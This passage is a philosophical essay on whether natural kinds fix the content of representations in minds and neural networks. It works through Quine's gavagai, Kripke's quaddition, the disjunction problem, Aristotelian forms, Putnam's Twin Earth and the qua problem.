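# Can natural kinds fix what a representation is about, in minds and in neural networks?

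## What it takes for a representation to be about one thing rather than another

A representation is something that is about something else. The word "dog" is about dogs, a road map is about roads, and a person who believes that the cat is on the mat has a belief about a cat. Metasemantics is the theory of why a word or thought has the meaning it has and not some other. One family of answers starts from the world rather than the mind. Nature has its own kinds, such as gold and tigers, and on this view those kinds limit, or even settle, what our words and thoughts mean. The idea goes back to Aristotle. Philosophers have revived it more than once in the last half-century, usually in reply to puzzles which seem to show that behaviour, causes and what is inside people's heads cannot fix meaning on their own.

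The *content* of a representation is what it is about or means. Its *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as ink on paper or the firing of some neurons. "Dog" and "chien" are different vehicles with the same content. A vehicle by itself is only ink or electricity, so we need to explain how it has any content at all. The same question arises for machines. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that engineers use "representation" for any internal encoding a neural network can use, and mostly work without an account of what fixes its content.

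Resemblance is not enough to determine what a representation is about. Dennis Stampe's 1977 example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, is a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. This suggests that a representation may be about what caused it, in the way that smoke means fire. But this kind of meaning doesn't allow for error. If there was no fire, the smoke never meant fire in that sense, whereas people do have false thoughts. A theory of content therefore has to allow a state to mean "dog" when no dog is present.

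A representation has *determinate* content when there is a fact that it means one thing rather than any rival. This is unrelated to determinism, since a brain state could come about by pure chance and still mean exactly one thing. Each of the following three puzzles threatens determinacy in a different way.

### Rabbits, sums and foxes

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist working on an unknown language with no interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". After some trials, the linguist finds that the speaker assents to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?". The speaker's behaviour fits the translation "rabbit", but it fits "undetached rabbit part" (such as a leg still on its rabbit) or "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life) just as well, because whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a rabbit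 part and a rabbit stage. Quine adds that the word might instead refer to the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or to the abstract property of rabbithood.

Pointing doesn't help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is aimed at all of these. To ask about sameness instead, the linguist must first decide which local phrase means "is the same as". Suppose he points to the ear, then to the foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. "Yes" would suggest whole rabbits and "no" would suggest parts. But if the phrase he has picked really means "is part of the same animal as", a speaker whose word means "rabbit part" will also answer yes. Quine claims that the linguist can always make compensating adjustments like this elsewhere in the translation and still match every observed assent and dissent. Hilary Putnam later applied the same strategy to a whole language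 in his permutation argument. Philosophers dispute whether such adjustments are always possible. Gareth Evans offered counterexamples in 1975, and others have since tried to repair Quine's argument.

Saul Kripke's puzzle, from his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, needs no foreign language. Take a woman who has done plenty of addition but never with a number as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary, but everyone has some such limit.) She now meets 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. An imagined sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is quaddition. The definition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives it after Kripke, is:

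x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every answer she has ever given is correct for both addition and quaddition. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 sum to 125, but asks why anyone should think that her "+" stood for addition rather than quaddition.

She cannot reply that she had told herself to say 125 in this case, since she had never thought about it. In a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke observes that he had given himself only finitely many examples of the function. It also doesn't help her to say that she learned a general rule and not a list of answers. She would have to state the rule in words, and the sceptic can reinterpret those words just as he reinterpreted "plus". Kripke thinks the sceptic's hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, he says, some fact about her past usage must make it false, and we should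 be able to say what that fact is.

The example uses arithmetic only for clarity (James Ross later used quaddition in an argument about whether thought can be physical). *Kripkenstein's Monster* (Lawson 2025) cites Paul Boghossian's remark that "dog" applies to unlimited cases, just as "plus" does. The word applies to every possible dog and nothing else, but any actual speaker has met at most a few hundred dogs.

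Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem arises for the simplest causal theory of content, on which a mental state means whatever causes it. Suppose dogs regularly cause a brain state, X, in some person, so that X means "dog" on this theory. One foggy evening, a fox causes X too. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog, but on this theory we could equally say that X means "dog or fox", in which case she has made no mistake. Any error can be removed in this way, by adding its cause to the content, so the theory can't distinguish correct representations from incorrect ones.

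Besides foxes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists LSD, a well-placed electrode, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" among the unwanted causes of X. The question can make someone think of a dog without making any mistake. A dog also causes X by way of an image on the retina, so a causal account has to explain why X means the dog rather than the image. Counting only what causes X under normal conditions, such as good light and a sensible distance, rules out the fox but not the retinal image, which is there in good light too. It also introduces another candidate for the content of X, "dog seen in good light". According to the encyclopedia, there is no agreed way to separate the causes that fix content from the others without relying on the notion of meaning. Landau and Keren raise the same problem for neural networks. Researchers may find an internal state that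 correlates reliably with dogs, but it will also correlate with many other things, and the correlation alone does not determine which of them is the content.

In all three cases, the available facts fit several possible contents. But the cases differ in where those contents diverge, which matters for solving the problem.

Any situation that contains a rabbit also contains undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa. Watching longer to see when a speaker says "Gavagai" therefore can't show which of the two the word means. The candidate meanings differ in how they divide a scene into things.

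Addition and quaddition give different answers for 68 + 57, but they differ only in cases this woman hasn't yet worked out. Working through more sums doesn't settle which function she means, because the sceptic can define a new function that differs from addition just beyond the sums she has done.

In the fox case, the rival interpretations already differ over an actual case. Nobody disputes that the fox was there and X occurred. The question is whether the fox is one of the causes that give X its content or whether X misfired. A solution to this problem may therefore not help with sums.

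### Ignorance, or no fact at all

An inscription in a dead script may never be readable because the evidence for its meaning is gone. Whoever carved it presumably meant something by it, so we are merely ignorant of what that was. Quine and Kripke's sceptic argue for the stronger conclusion that, in their cases, there is no fact to be ignorant of. The existence of many rival interpretations doesn't establish this by itself.

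Quine's argument depends on a premise about what meaning could be. He argues in his preface that people learn language entirely from cues that others can also observe, so we are justified in comparing meanings only in terms of people's dispositions to respond overtly to observable stimulation. If those dispositions are all there is to meaning, and they fit several translations, then nothing makes one translation the right one. A reader who rejects the premise can accept everything Quine says about rabbits and conclude only that the linguist has a hard job, since something in the speaker's brain that the linguist can't see may determine which translation is right.

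Kripke's sceptic will accept any fact as an answer, including facts about someone's private thoughts and experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), he also grants the woman a perfect memory and access to everything in her mind and behaviour that could bear on what she meant. If she still can't find a fact that makes addition what she meant, it can hardly be because the fact is hidden from her. Lawson says that, on the usual reading, the sceptic's point is that there is nothing we mean, not that we are unsure what we mean. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees, and thinks the question about knowledge matters more to the argument than this reading allows. Kripke himself calls the conclusion "insane and intolerable", and hardly anyone accepts it as it stands, but it is difficult to say which step is wrong.

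Appealing to thoughts instead of words does not answer the sceptic. Boghossian noticed that the sceptic's arguments rely only on what contents are like, not on what the things that have them are like. If the arguments work against the word "plus", they also work against the thought of adding and anything else with content, "whether it was mental or not".

As Lawson presents the challenge, a satisfactory answer has to be a fact about the speaker. The woman examines her past behaviour, her mental images and her instructions to herself. Nobody in the story considers whether the things she is talking about might differ from the other candidates in some way that has nothing to do with her.

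### Kinds in nature

Natural kinds are supposed to provide a difference of that sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural when the grouping follows the structure of the world rather than what people want or do. Gold is a standard example. All samples of gold share an atomic structure, so a chemist who learns how one sample behaves has learned a great deal about the rest. By contrast, we can learn about somebody's budget from the category "footwear under $100", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, but very little about shoes. Daly's *Natural kinds* (2011) gives a more extreme example, the contents of dustbins, which have no unifying feature at all.

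Tigers are the other stock example of a natural kind. Biological species were once considered the best examples, but philosophers now dispute whether they are natural kinds at all. The chemical elements have sharp boundaries. Chlorine has seventeen protons, argon has eighteen, and no atom has a number in between. Living things vary more gradually, and some philosophers think that any boundary across a smooth gradation must be one we drew.

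The most useful contrast here is grue, a contrived category from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Given some future time t, a thing is *grue* if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Yet we expect an emerald first examined after t to be green, not blue. Goodman's definition doesn't require anything to change colour at t, though some retellings do. Goodman was concerned with prediction, not meaning, but grue is plainly related to quaddition, since each matches its ordinary counterpart in all the cases so far and differs from it afterwards.

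Goodman attributed the difference between grue and green not to nature but to our linguistic practices, specifically the words people have actually used to describe the world and make predictions about it. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, instead connected the puzzle with what he called our "innate flair" for natural kinds.

Natural kinds look like a remedy because most of the rival contents in these puzzles are things that nobody would have thought of without a philosophical motive. If rabbits and dogs are real divisions in nature, and dog-or-foxes and grue things are not, that difference favours the ordinary content. It would be the same for every speaker, however little they knew about zoology, and introspection might never reveal it. At least one causal theorist, Robert Rupert, restricted his theory of content to natural kinds because he thought this was necessary to block the disjunction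 problem. Adams and Aizawa (2017), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, doubt that it was, given his other assumptions.

The remedy depends on three claims, and someone could accept the first without the others. The first is that the world has kinds. Conventionalists deny this, and Kendig (2023), in *Natural kinds*, warns that the favourite metaphor for it, Plato's image of carving nature at its joints, presupposes that nature is already divided up. John Dupré accepts that there are kinds but thinks there are countless ways of sorting things into them, which cut across one another and have equally good claims to be objective. The second claim is that kinds narrow down what a representation could mean, and the more of these ways of sorting there are, the less kinds can do that.

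The third claim is that natural kinds select the content of a particular state. Even the fox example is a problem for this claim. Suppose we rule out "dog or fox" as a candidate because no natural kind corresponds to it. Zoologists put dogs and foxes in one family, the Canidae, so "canid" is still a candidate, and it is true of the animal in the fog.

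## The Aristotelian answer: things have natures, and thought takes on their form

Most theories of content try to connect a thought with its object from the outside, through causes or behaviour. Aristotle and his medieval followers, above all Thomas Aquinas, believed that the thought and its object share a *form*. A thing's form is what makes it the kind of thing it is, and when somebody thinks about the thing, that same form is present in their mind. Several philosophers still defend a version of this view, and have argued about it at length with Hilary Putnam, who admired Aristotle and wanted to keep much of his realism. Putnam used his dog Shlomit as an example against the theory, but the same example can also help explain it.

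### From the dog to the thought

The dog Shlomit was made of flesh and bone, which were made of chemicals. A vat of the same chemicals could not bark or digest food, because it would lack the dog's organisation. This organisation is roughly what Aristotelians mean by form, provided we think of it as a cause of what the animal does. Ross, in *Real Natures*, gives the simpler example of a New England stone wall. If a builder fits loose stones together so that they hold one another in place, the wall can resist frost and keep its slope, which the stones could not do on their own. Ross concludes that the structure is as real as the stones. He finds such structures at every scale, from atoms to galaxies, as if there were "software everywhere".

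A thing's form also determines its kind. Lassie and Shlomit are both dogs because their bodies are organised in the same way. They are two dogs rather than one because they are made of different matter.

The view also makes a stranger claim, that when Putnam thinks of a dog, the form that makes Shlomit a dog is in his intellect too, without her flesh and bones. John Haldane's *Realism with a Metaphysical Skull* (2002) explains how this could be true without there being a dog in his head, by distinguishing two ways of having a form. Shlomit has dogness *naturally*, which makes her a dog, while Putnam's thought has it *intentionally*, which makes it a thought of a dog. Only something that has the form naturally is an instance of it, so the thought isn't itself a dog.

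Haldane thinks that the senses get us part of the way there. Seeing Shlomit changes an organ of Putnam's body, so what he gets from sight is still particular, such as the brown of this animal's coat. The intellect leaves out whatever belongs to this animal alone, and what remains applies to any dog. (Haldane infers that thinking is not a bodily activity, because he holds that a form in matter is always the form of some particular thing.)

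On this view, Putnam's thought is about dogs because it has the form of dogs, and nothing else has to connect the thought to the animals.

Putnam's thought can have "the same form" as Shlomit without dogness leaving her and entering him. Edward Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, explains that the form of Socrates exists in Socrates himself, where it grounds his powers. Humanness as a universal, something common to all human beings, exists only in an intellect that has abstracted it from Socrates, Aristotle and the rest. Ross similarly holds that the nature of a ruby is complete in every stone, but that one stone's nature is not numerically the same as another's. So Shlomit and Lassie each have their own form, and only a mind has dogness in general. When Haldane writes that thought and object are "formally identical", he explains that they are alike in kind,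 though they exist in very different ways.

### What form adds to a causal link

Suppose Putnam is looking at the dog Shlomit. Light bounces off her coat, forms an image on each retina and sets off activity in his brain. Her parents, the sun and the air in the room also contribute to what happens in his head. Haldane thinks this is the deeper problem behind Putnam's permutation argument. If we have only causes to go on, there are far too many, and none stands out as the one that makes the thought about a dog.

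Materialists answer this, as Putnam described in 1984, by saying that causation is more than regularity and that things have real powers to bring about their effects. On this view, Shlomit's power to produce thoughts in people who see her might connect her to those thoughts. This is already close to Aristotle's view that a thing has powers because of its form.

Haldane thinks every step from a dog to a thought about it happens through ordinary causes, which the medievals called efficient causes, and he ridicules the idea of forms floating through the air like a smell. But the process begins in something with the structure of a dog and ends in a thought with the same form, so he says that the causes *carry* form from one to the other. A rough comparison is a tune, which can pass from a groove in a record to an electrical signal and then to the air, although these are made of quite different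 things.

Unlike the simple causal theory, the Aristotelian account allows for mistakes. When a fox in the fog makes someone think "dog", an Aristotelian can say that the person already has the form of a dog in mind from earlier dogs and has applied it to the wrong animal. The Thomist John O'Callaghan, in *Distinguer pour Unir*, notes that Aquinas located truth in judgement, where the intellect puts together what it had grasped separately. By the same reasoning, the person understands what a dog is but wrongly judges that the thing in the fog is one.

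This works only if the form the person took from those earlier dogs was the form of a dog, not of a canid, which would also fit the fox.

### Which claims about kinds have arguments behind them

The Aristotelian answer depends on all three claims from the previous section: that the world has natural kinds, that these kinds narrow down what a thought could be about, and that they determine what a given thought is about. The arguments support some of these claims much better than others.

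The claim that the world has kinds gets the most support. Haldane argues that anything we can think about must have structure, because we couldn't say or think anything about something without it. Ross argues from the regular behaviour of things. A law of nature describes how lead solder melts but doesn't make it melt, so Ross concludes that the explanation must lie in the solder. These are respectable arguments for real structure, but they don't show that the structure sorts things into a single set of kinds. Ross allows that we could conceptualise the same natures differently and express them in different laws with no loss to science.

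Forms somewhat narrow the options for what a representation is about. No animal is organised as a dog-or-fox, and nothing has a structure that makes it grue. Aristotelians can also give whole rabbits priority over Quine's undetached rabbit parts, because in their view a leg is what it is only as part of a living animal, and a severed hand is a hand in name only.

But priority doesn't rule out the parts as objects of thought, since anatomists think about them. People can also think about the contents of a dustbin, which share no nature. To allow for such thoughts, an Aristotelian has to say that the mind can combine forms and take on superficial ones, such as brownness. Ross makes a similar point in *Real Natures*, where he says that the forms through which we make judgements about things are mostly incidental and "seldom 'the essence'". That seems right about how people think, but every form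 we allow is another candidate for what a thought is about. Shlomit, for example, was a dog, a mammal and a pet, and she had a coat of some particular colour.

The claim about selection matters most for aboutness, and the support for it is indirect. Haldane argues that causes alone leave content open, that our thoughts plainly have content, and that a shared form would account for it. If the first two points are right, something must settle what Putnam's thought is about, but they don't explain why the thought has one of Shlomit's forms and not another.

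### Self-identifying objects

Putnam's earlier objection is to the first claim. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he accused realists of believing in "self-identifying objects", whose kinds and, in effect, labels are fixed independently of us. He thought such objects were impossible because we divide the world into objects by adopting a way of describing it. Before anyone describes the world, on his view, there is no fact about which objects there are or how they group together.

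Someone who believes in forms will accept half of the accusation, that Shlomit was a dog whether or not anybody had a word for dogs. It doesn't follow that she chose a label, because her being a dog doesn't by itself attach any word or thought to her. Aristotelians explain that attachment separately, by saying that a thinker takes on her form.

Putnam later gave up the position behind this objection. In a message to Sanjit Chakraborty, printed in *Engaging Putnam* (Conant and Chakraborty 2022), he says he held it from 1976 to 1990, when he regarded even our causal connections with things as part of our theory of the world, and so as dependent on the mind. He came to think that these connections hold whether or not we could ever confirm that they do.

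By 1994 Putnam was defending what he called "Aristotelian realism without Aristotelian metaphysics". He now held that we perceive things themselves, with no mental picture between us and them. Haldane welcomed this but complained that Putnam never explained how such contact with the world is possible. Haldane thought that only forms could explain it, so Putnam's realism needed Aristotelian metaphysics.

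### How many natures does a dog have?

Putnam's other objection, from his 1993 paper "Aristotle after Wittgenstein", is that a dog has too many forms. He can make this objection without denying that dogs exist independently of us. *The Plurality of Forms Now and Then* (O'Callaghan 2008) points out that by 1993 Putnam had granted that form might escape his older arguments against a built-in link between mind and world.

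In Putnam's argument, as O'Callaghan reports it, an evolutionary biologist defines being a dog by descent, a geneticist by genes, and an anatomist by the structure of the body. If a laboratory built an animal from organic chemicals and gave it exactly a dog's DNA, the geneticist would count it as a dog, but the evolutionary biologist would call it an artefact because it has no canine ancestors. Putnam thinks that several things, though not just anything, can be the nature of dogs, and that which of them we treat as essential depends on our interests.

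O'Callaghan first replies that two different descriptions can be true of the same thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both describe Venus, and Putnam's own example was that creatures with hearts are the same creatures as those with kidneys. O'Callaghan admits that this reply isn't enough. Aristotelians say that a concept has the same form as its object, so Putnam can argue that, for them, three different concepts of a dog would require three different forms.

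O'Callaghan thinks there is a better reply in Aquinas, who faced a similar argument in the thirteenth century. Human beings grow as plants do, sense as animals do, and also reason, so some of Aquinas's contemporaries concluded that each of us has several souls. Aquinas answered that a creature with several souls would not really be one creature, and that a single form must be responsible for all these activities. O'Callaghan says the same about dogs. The anatomist studies the bones *of dogs* and the geneticist studies the genes *of dogs*, so both study different aspects of one nature. Without a common subject they could not disagree, just as a zoologist and a baseball manager do not disagree when they give different accounts of what a bat is.

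Aquinas's argument is a good reason to think that Shlomit had one form. Her growth, digestion and barking were not the work of separate agents in one body. But the laboratory animal could be just as unified, and that wouldn't settle whether it has the same form as she did. An Aristotelian might say that it does, because it has all the same powers and its origin doesn't matter. That answer agrees with the geneticist's rather than the evolutionary biologist's, and we would need a reason to prefer it that doesn't come from an interest in genes.

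O'Callaghan uses the laboratory animal against Putnam. He says that if the two biologists disagree about which animals are dogs, they may be talking about different kinds, which would unsurprisingly have different essences. This may rescue the idea that each kind has a single essence, but it doesn't help fix what a thought is about. If one kind is based on descent and another on genes, Shlomit belonged to both, and Putnam's thought of a dog could be about either.

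In his published comment on Haldane's chapter, Putnam describes a different reply from Haldane. If each science gives a correct account of what a dog is, we can combine the accounts and call the result the form. Putnam saw two problems with this. First, the accounts don't pick out exactly the same animals. Aboriginal Australians regard the dingo as a typical dog, while most Americans think of it as another species. Second, if we keep adding every account that was true of the dog Shlomit in some context, we will end up with a description that is true only of Shlomit.

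The point about the dingo seems to me the stronger of the two. Haldane could answer the other by considering only accounts that explain what dogs do, which would stop the list from growing until it fitted only one animal. But the remaining accounts could still disagree about dingoes and about the animal from the laboratory.

### Aristotle's own classifications

Putnam attacks the belief that a natural kind has one definite nature. It is less clear that Aristotle thought there was one correct way to sort animals into kinds. He is traditionally read that way, but *Aristotle's Pluralistic Realism* (Henry, 2011) argues that his biology shows otherwise.

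When Aristotle writes about reproduction, he divides animals into those that bear live young, those that lay eggs, those that produce larvae and those that arise spontaneously. When he writes about movement, he divides them into groups such as walkers, swimmers and fliers, or by number of feet. When he writes about how they cool themselves, he groups them by whether they have lungs, gills or a vibrating membrane. These divisions cut across one another. Whales belong with fish as swimmers, with people as live-bearers, and with birds as animals that have lungs. Aristotle comments on these overlaps and, on Henry's reading, never treats one of the divisions as the true one.

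Aristotle even puts some animals under two headings that would normally exclude each other. He treats the ostrich as a bird to explain its feathers and two legs, and as a quadruped to explain its eyelashes and what he took to be its hoofs. Similarly, he thinks the ape lacks a tail because it is a biped and lacks haunches because it is a quadruped.

Pierre Pellegrin argued in 1982 that Aristotle adapted his classifications to the needs of the moment. Henry agrees about the flexibility but thinks that Aristotle was also a realist. On his reading, a group is a genuine kind only if a common cause produces the features its members share. Egg-layers qualify, because Aristotle believed that they were all colder and more solid by nature than live-bearers. He used differences in how cold they were to explain why birds lay hard-shelled eggs and most fish lay soft ones. The biology is wrong, but it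 illustrates the principle that a biologist chooses among divisions that are real regardless of that choice.

Henry argues that an ostrich has one essence made up of many attributes, some typical of birds and others of quadrupeds. He thereby avoids giving it two essences, which Aristotle would certainly have rejected. This resembles Haldane's idea of joining the accounts together, but it is easier to defend because ostriches have all the features Henry combines, while the tests Haldane combined disagree about which animals are dogs.

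If Henry is right, Putnam's observation that we can classify a dog in several legitimate ways would not have troubled Aristotle, but it remains a problem for anyone who wants kinds to fix what a representation is about. The dog Shlomit could bear live young, walked on four legs and had lungs, so she belonged to at least three overlapping kinds that Henry's Aristotle would regard as real. An Aristotelian could reply that *dog* is special because it is the narrowest of her kinds. But Aristotle himself could plainly think about live-bearers in general, so a thought isn't automatically about the narrowest kind.

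Which kind is relevant to a biologist depends on what they want to explain. A biologist who wants to know how animals keep cool will think of Shlomit as an animal with lungs. If aims select the content of thoughts in the same way, we still have to explain the content of the aims. The aim in this example is already about keeping cool, and we would need to explain how it came to be about that and not something else.

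### Does a shared form explain aboutness?

In his comment on Haldane, Putnam accepts that being a dog is a way for something to be, and that when he correctly thinks of Shlomit as a dog, the way he thinks she is and the way she is are the same. If this is what Haldane means by a shared form, Putnam has no objection. But he can't make sense of the further claim that his thinking "takes on" dogness, since, as he writes, "My thinking is not a dog."

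This is a little unfair, because Haldane had said explicitly that a thought can have dogness without being an instance of it. But his theory then depends on what it means to have dogness intentionally. If it just means being a thought about dogs, then it is true that Putnam's thought is about dogs because it has dogness intentionally, but this doesn't explain anything.

Putnam makes a similar complaint about the dog. He says that claiming Shlomit's form makes her a dog sounds like claiming that being a dog makes her a dog. Aristotelians have a good answer to this. As Ross's wall shows, "form" can stand for a particular arrangement that causes particular effects, and we can investigate how that arrangement works. This answer is much harder to give for a thought of a dog, which has no legs and doesn't digest food. If the thought's structure resembles a dog's in some more abstract way, Haldane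 doesn't say how we could recognise the resemblance without already knowing what the thought is about.

He does put one condition on thoughts that isn't circular. A thought can have the form of a dog only because there have been dogs, whose form reached the thinker through their effects. The thought's history therefore helps fix its content, which explains why a state that merely happened to resemble a dog thought would not be one. But everything that reached Putnam from Shlomit came from a mammal as well as a dog, so the condition doesn't determine which form he ended up with.

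The traditional answer is that the intellect has a power to pick out the natures of things. In *The Fate of the Analysis*, Ross describes human intelligence as an active ability to recognise structures in nature. He also counts among the lasting results of recent philosophy the finding that what we say about a material thing never determines exactly which thing we are talking about. He claims that we can discern real structures despite this indeterminacy, but he doesn't claim that the structures remove it.

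Perhaps we do have a basic ability to grasp forms. It certainly seems to most people that they can tell whether they are thinking about dogs or about mammals. But when A. J. Ayer proposed that a basic act of recognition connects signs with what they stand for, Putnam objected that postulating such an act does not analyse the connection. The same objection applies to a basic ability to grasp forms. Putnam's own later realism also rests on human abilities that he describes but does not explain, so he cannot fairly demand that every philosopher explain them. Haldane, though, offered forms as the explanation that Putnam had left out. He would therefore have to explain what gives Putnam's thought the form of a dog, and not the form of a mammal, when Putnam looks at Shlomit.

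## How a sample and its kind fix a word's reference

Haldane's account required the form of a dog to get from the animal into the thinker's mind. Around 1970, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam each described how a thing's nature could help fix what a word means without entering anyone's mind. People encounter some samples and intend the word to apply to anything of the same kind. The nature of the samples then determines what the word applies to, even if nobody knows what that nature is.

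Ayers (1981), in *Locke Versus Aristotle on Natural Kinds*, points out that Kripke's position is in some ways very like the Aristotelian one that John Locke attacked in the seventeenth century. But Kripke and Putnam had other concerns. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, says that Kripke was interested in necessity, while Putnam wanted to explain how scientists can learn radically new things about acids and still be talking about acids.

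### Naming a kind

Both rejected the view that a word applies to whatever fits the description each speaker has in mind. *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (Koslicki, 2008) gives the example of "tiger", for which the description might be of a four-legged, meat-eating, cat-like animal with a tawny coat and black stripes. But a robot could fit this description without being a tiger. And if we were wrong about the stripes, perhaps because of a mass hallucination, the animals would still be tigers.

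Suppose someone points to a glass of water and says "this liquid is called water". According to Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, the speaker is laying down a condition that something has to meet to be water, which is being the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. The speaker may not know what makes two samples the same liquid, but it depends on their chemical composition. Because the stuff in the glass is H2O, the word applies to H2O everywhere. On this account, "water" had its *extension*, the set of things it is true of, long before there were any chemists.

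Putnam also states the condition in terms of possible worlds, meaning the different ways things might have been:

In any possible world, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as what "this" refers to in the actual world.

The word "actual" makes "water" apply only to the kind of liquid in the real glass, even when we are imagining how things might have been. Without it, "water" would apply in each possible world to whatever was in the glass in that world. So if the lakes had contained some other clear liquid, they would not have contained water. Putnam later decided that such claims about all possible worlds were too strong, but Hacking argues that the rest of Putnam's theory does not need them.

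Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, considers a speaker who tries to define "water" by pointing at a glass but mistakenly points at gin. The speaker would not want this definition to stand, because it presupposes that the liquid in the glass is the same as most of what the community calls "water". If that presupposition is false, a "fallback" condition applies instead, so a single bad sample does little harm.

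Most people who use a word never took part in any naming. Kripke's model for this is a baby's name. The parents choose it and tell their friends, who tell other people, until somebody who has never met the child can talk about her by name. In the same way, people who have never seen gold can talk about gold. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) sets out the version developed by Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, in which an initial "dubbing" and later "groundings" in further samples fix the reference, and everyone else borrows it. Borrowers can use the word correctly even if everything they believe about the kind is false. (Some philosophers think that language models might borrow reference too, from the people who wrote their training text.)

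Hacking's example of cholesterol illustrates this. The French chemist Michel-Eugène Chevreul named it in 1815, and most people who worry about their cholesterol today couldn't identify it in a test tube.

What a word refers to can also depend on other speakers, which Putnam calls the division of linguistic labour. He says he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he says "elm" he means elms, because he relies on other people in his community who can tell the difference.

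### Twin Earth

In Putnam's best-known story, Twin Earth is a distant planet almost exactly like ours, where people even speak English. But the liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst isn't H2O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures it is indistinguishable from water.

In 1750, no one on Earth or Twin Earth knows enough chemistry to tell H2O from XYZ. Putnam lets us suppose that Oscar, who lives on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and the same interior monologue. Yet Putnam holds that when they say "water", Oscar's word applies to H2O and his double's to XYZ. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called the liquid in a lake "water", he would have made a mistake that scientists on Earth would take about another fifty years to discover. Putnam concludes that meanings "just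 ain't in the head".

Oscar intends to use the word for the same liquid as the samples around him, and his double has exactly the same sort of intention. The word differs in meaning between them because the lakes on their two planets supply samples with different chemistry, and that chemistry determines which other things count as the same liquid.

This gives Putnam an answer to one version of the disjunction problem. A glass of XYZ would make Oscar say "water" as readily as a glass of H2O, so on the simple causal theory his word would mean "H2O or XYZ". Putnam can say that the word excludes XYZ because XYZ is not the same liquid as Oscar's samples.

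Some philosophers disagree with Putnam's judgement about the story. They think that in 1750 "water" covered any liquid that was sufficiently water-like, in which case Oscar would have made no mistake on Twin Earth. Segal, in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, denies that the contents of ordinary concepts of liquids and animals depend on the outside world at all. Putnam himself became less strict, and in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982) he says that whether he treats the Twin Earth word as the same as ours depends on why he is translating it.

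The elm example is harder to resist, because it doesn't rely on chemistry that nobody knew at the time. If Putnam points at a beech and calls it an elm, he is wrong. Someone who thinks descriptions fix reference might reply that Putnam does associate a description with "elm", namely "whatever the experts call an elm". But the experts can't all mean elms by deferring to experts, so somebody has to be connected with the trees in another way.

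*Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) notes that philosophers have never agreed on what this connection is. The Twin Earth story doesn't help much either. It shows how samples might fix which of two liquids a word refers to when the liquids are on different planets and the speaker has encountered only one. It is much less clear how samples could fix which of two kinds a word refers to when both are in the same glass.

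### The qua problem

Suppose an early speaker introduces the word "tiger" by pointing at a tiger. The word is meant to apply to anything of the same kind as the sample, but the sample is also a cat, a mammal and a predator. The speaker somehow has to name the animal *as* a tiger and not as a mammal. Devitt and Sterelny discuss this as the *qua* problem, from the Latin word for "as".

Further samples can rule out meanings that are too narrow, but not ones that are too broad. If the speaker also applied the word to a lion, we could rule out "tiger" as its meaning. But every tiger is also a cat, a mammal and an animal, so no number of tigers will rule out those broader meanings.

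Chemical samples raise the same difficulty. Ordinary iron is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element whose atoms differ in weight. Putnam asked whether a lump of one pure isotope is the same substance as ordinary iron, and answered, in a remark Hacking quotes, that "it may depend on our interests. (This is the sort of talk Kripke hates!)"

Hacking thinks Putnam had headed off the qua problem from the beginning, because Putnam held that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in *important* physical properties, and that what is important depends on our interests. Usually we care most about what a liquid is made of, but not always. Medieval alchemists were fascinated by aqua regia, a mixture of one part nitric acid to three or four parts hydrochloric acid, because it dissolves gold, which neither acid can do alone. For them, "the same liquid" meant any liquid with this power, whatever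 its exact proportions.

This seems a sensible account of how people use words. But as an explanation of content, it has the same problem as the appeal to the biologist's aims, because the alchemists' interest in dissolving gold was already about gold.

Philosophers have tried several other repairs, the most direct of which is to put a description back in. Perhaps the speaker thinks of the sample as a member of a *species*, and intends the word for that species. This excludes mammals and predators, and it requires the speaker to know much less than the old theory did, since a person can think "that species of animal" without knowing anything true about tigers in particular. But the concept of a species must also get its content somehow, and if the speaker learned "species" from samples too, the qua problem comes back for that word. The regress might stop at a few very general concepts that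 get their content in some other way. The sample theory would then explain many words by means of a few concepts it doesn't explain, which would be progress but would not show that samples and kinds are enough.

Another repair adds contrast cases. The speaker points to a lion and says "not one of those", which rules out "cat", "mammal" and "predator" as meanings of the word. This seems to require that the speaker already understand "not", but a disposition to withhold the word from lions could replace that understanding. However, people also withhold words by mistake. Somebody who refuses to call a white tiger a tiger has made an error, and the refusal doesn't exclude white tigers from the word's meaning. We would need to know what the word means to tell which refusals count, which is the disjunction problem again. Contrast cases also leave many strange candidates in place, since pointing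 to a lion doesn't rule out "tiger or zebra".

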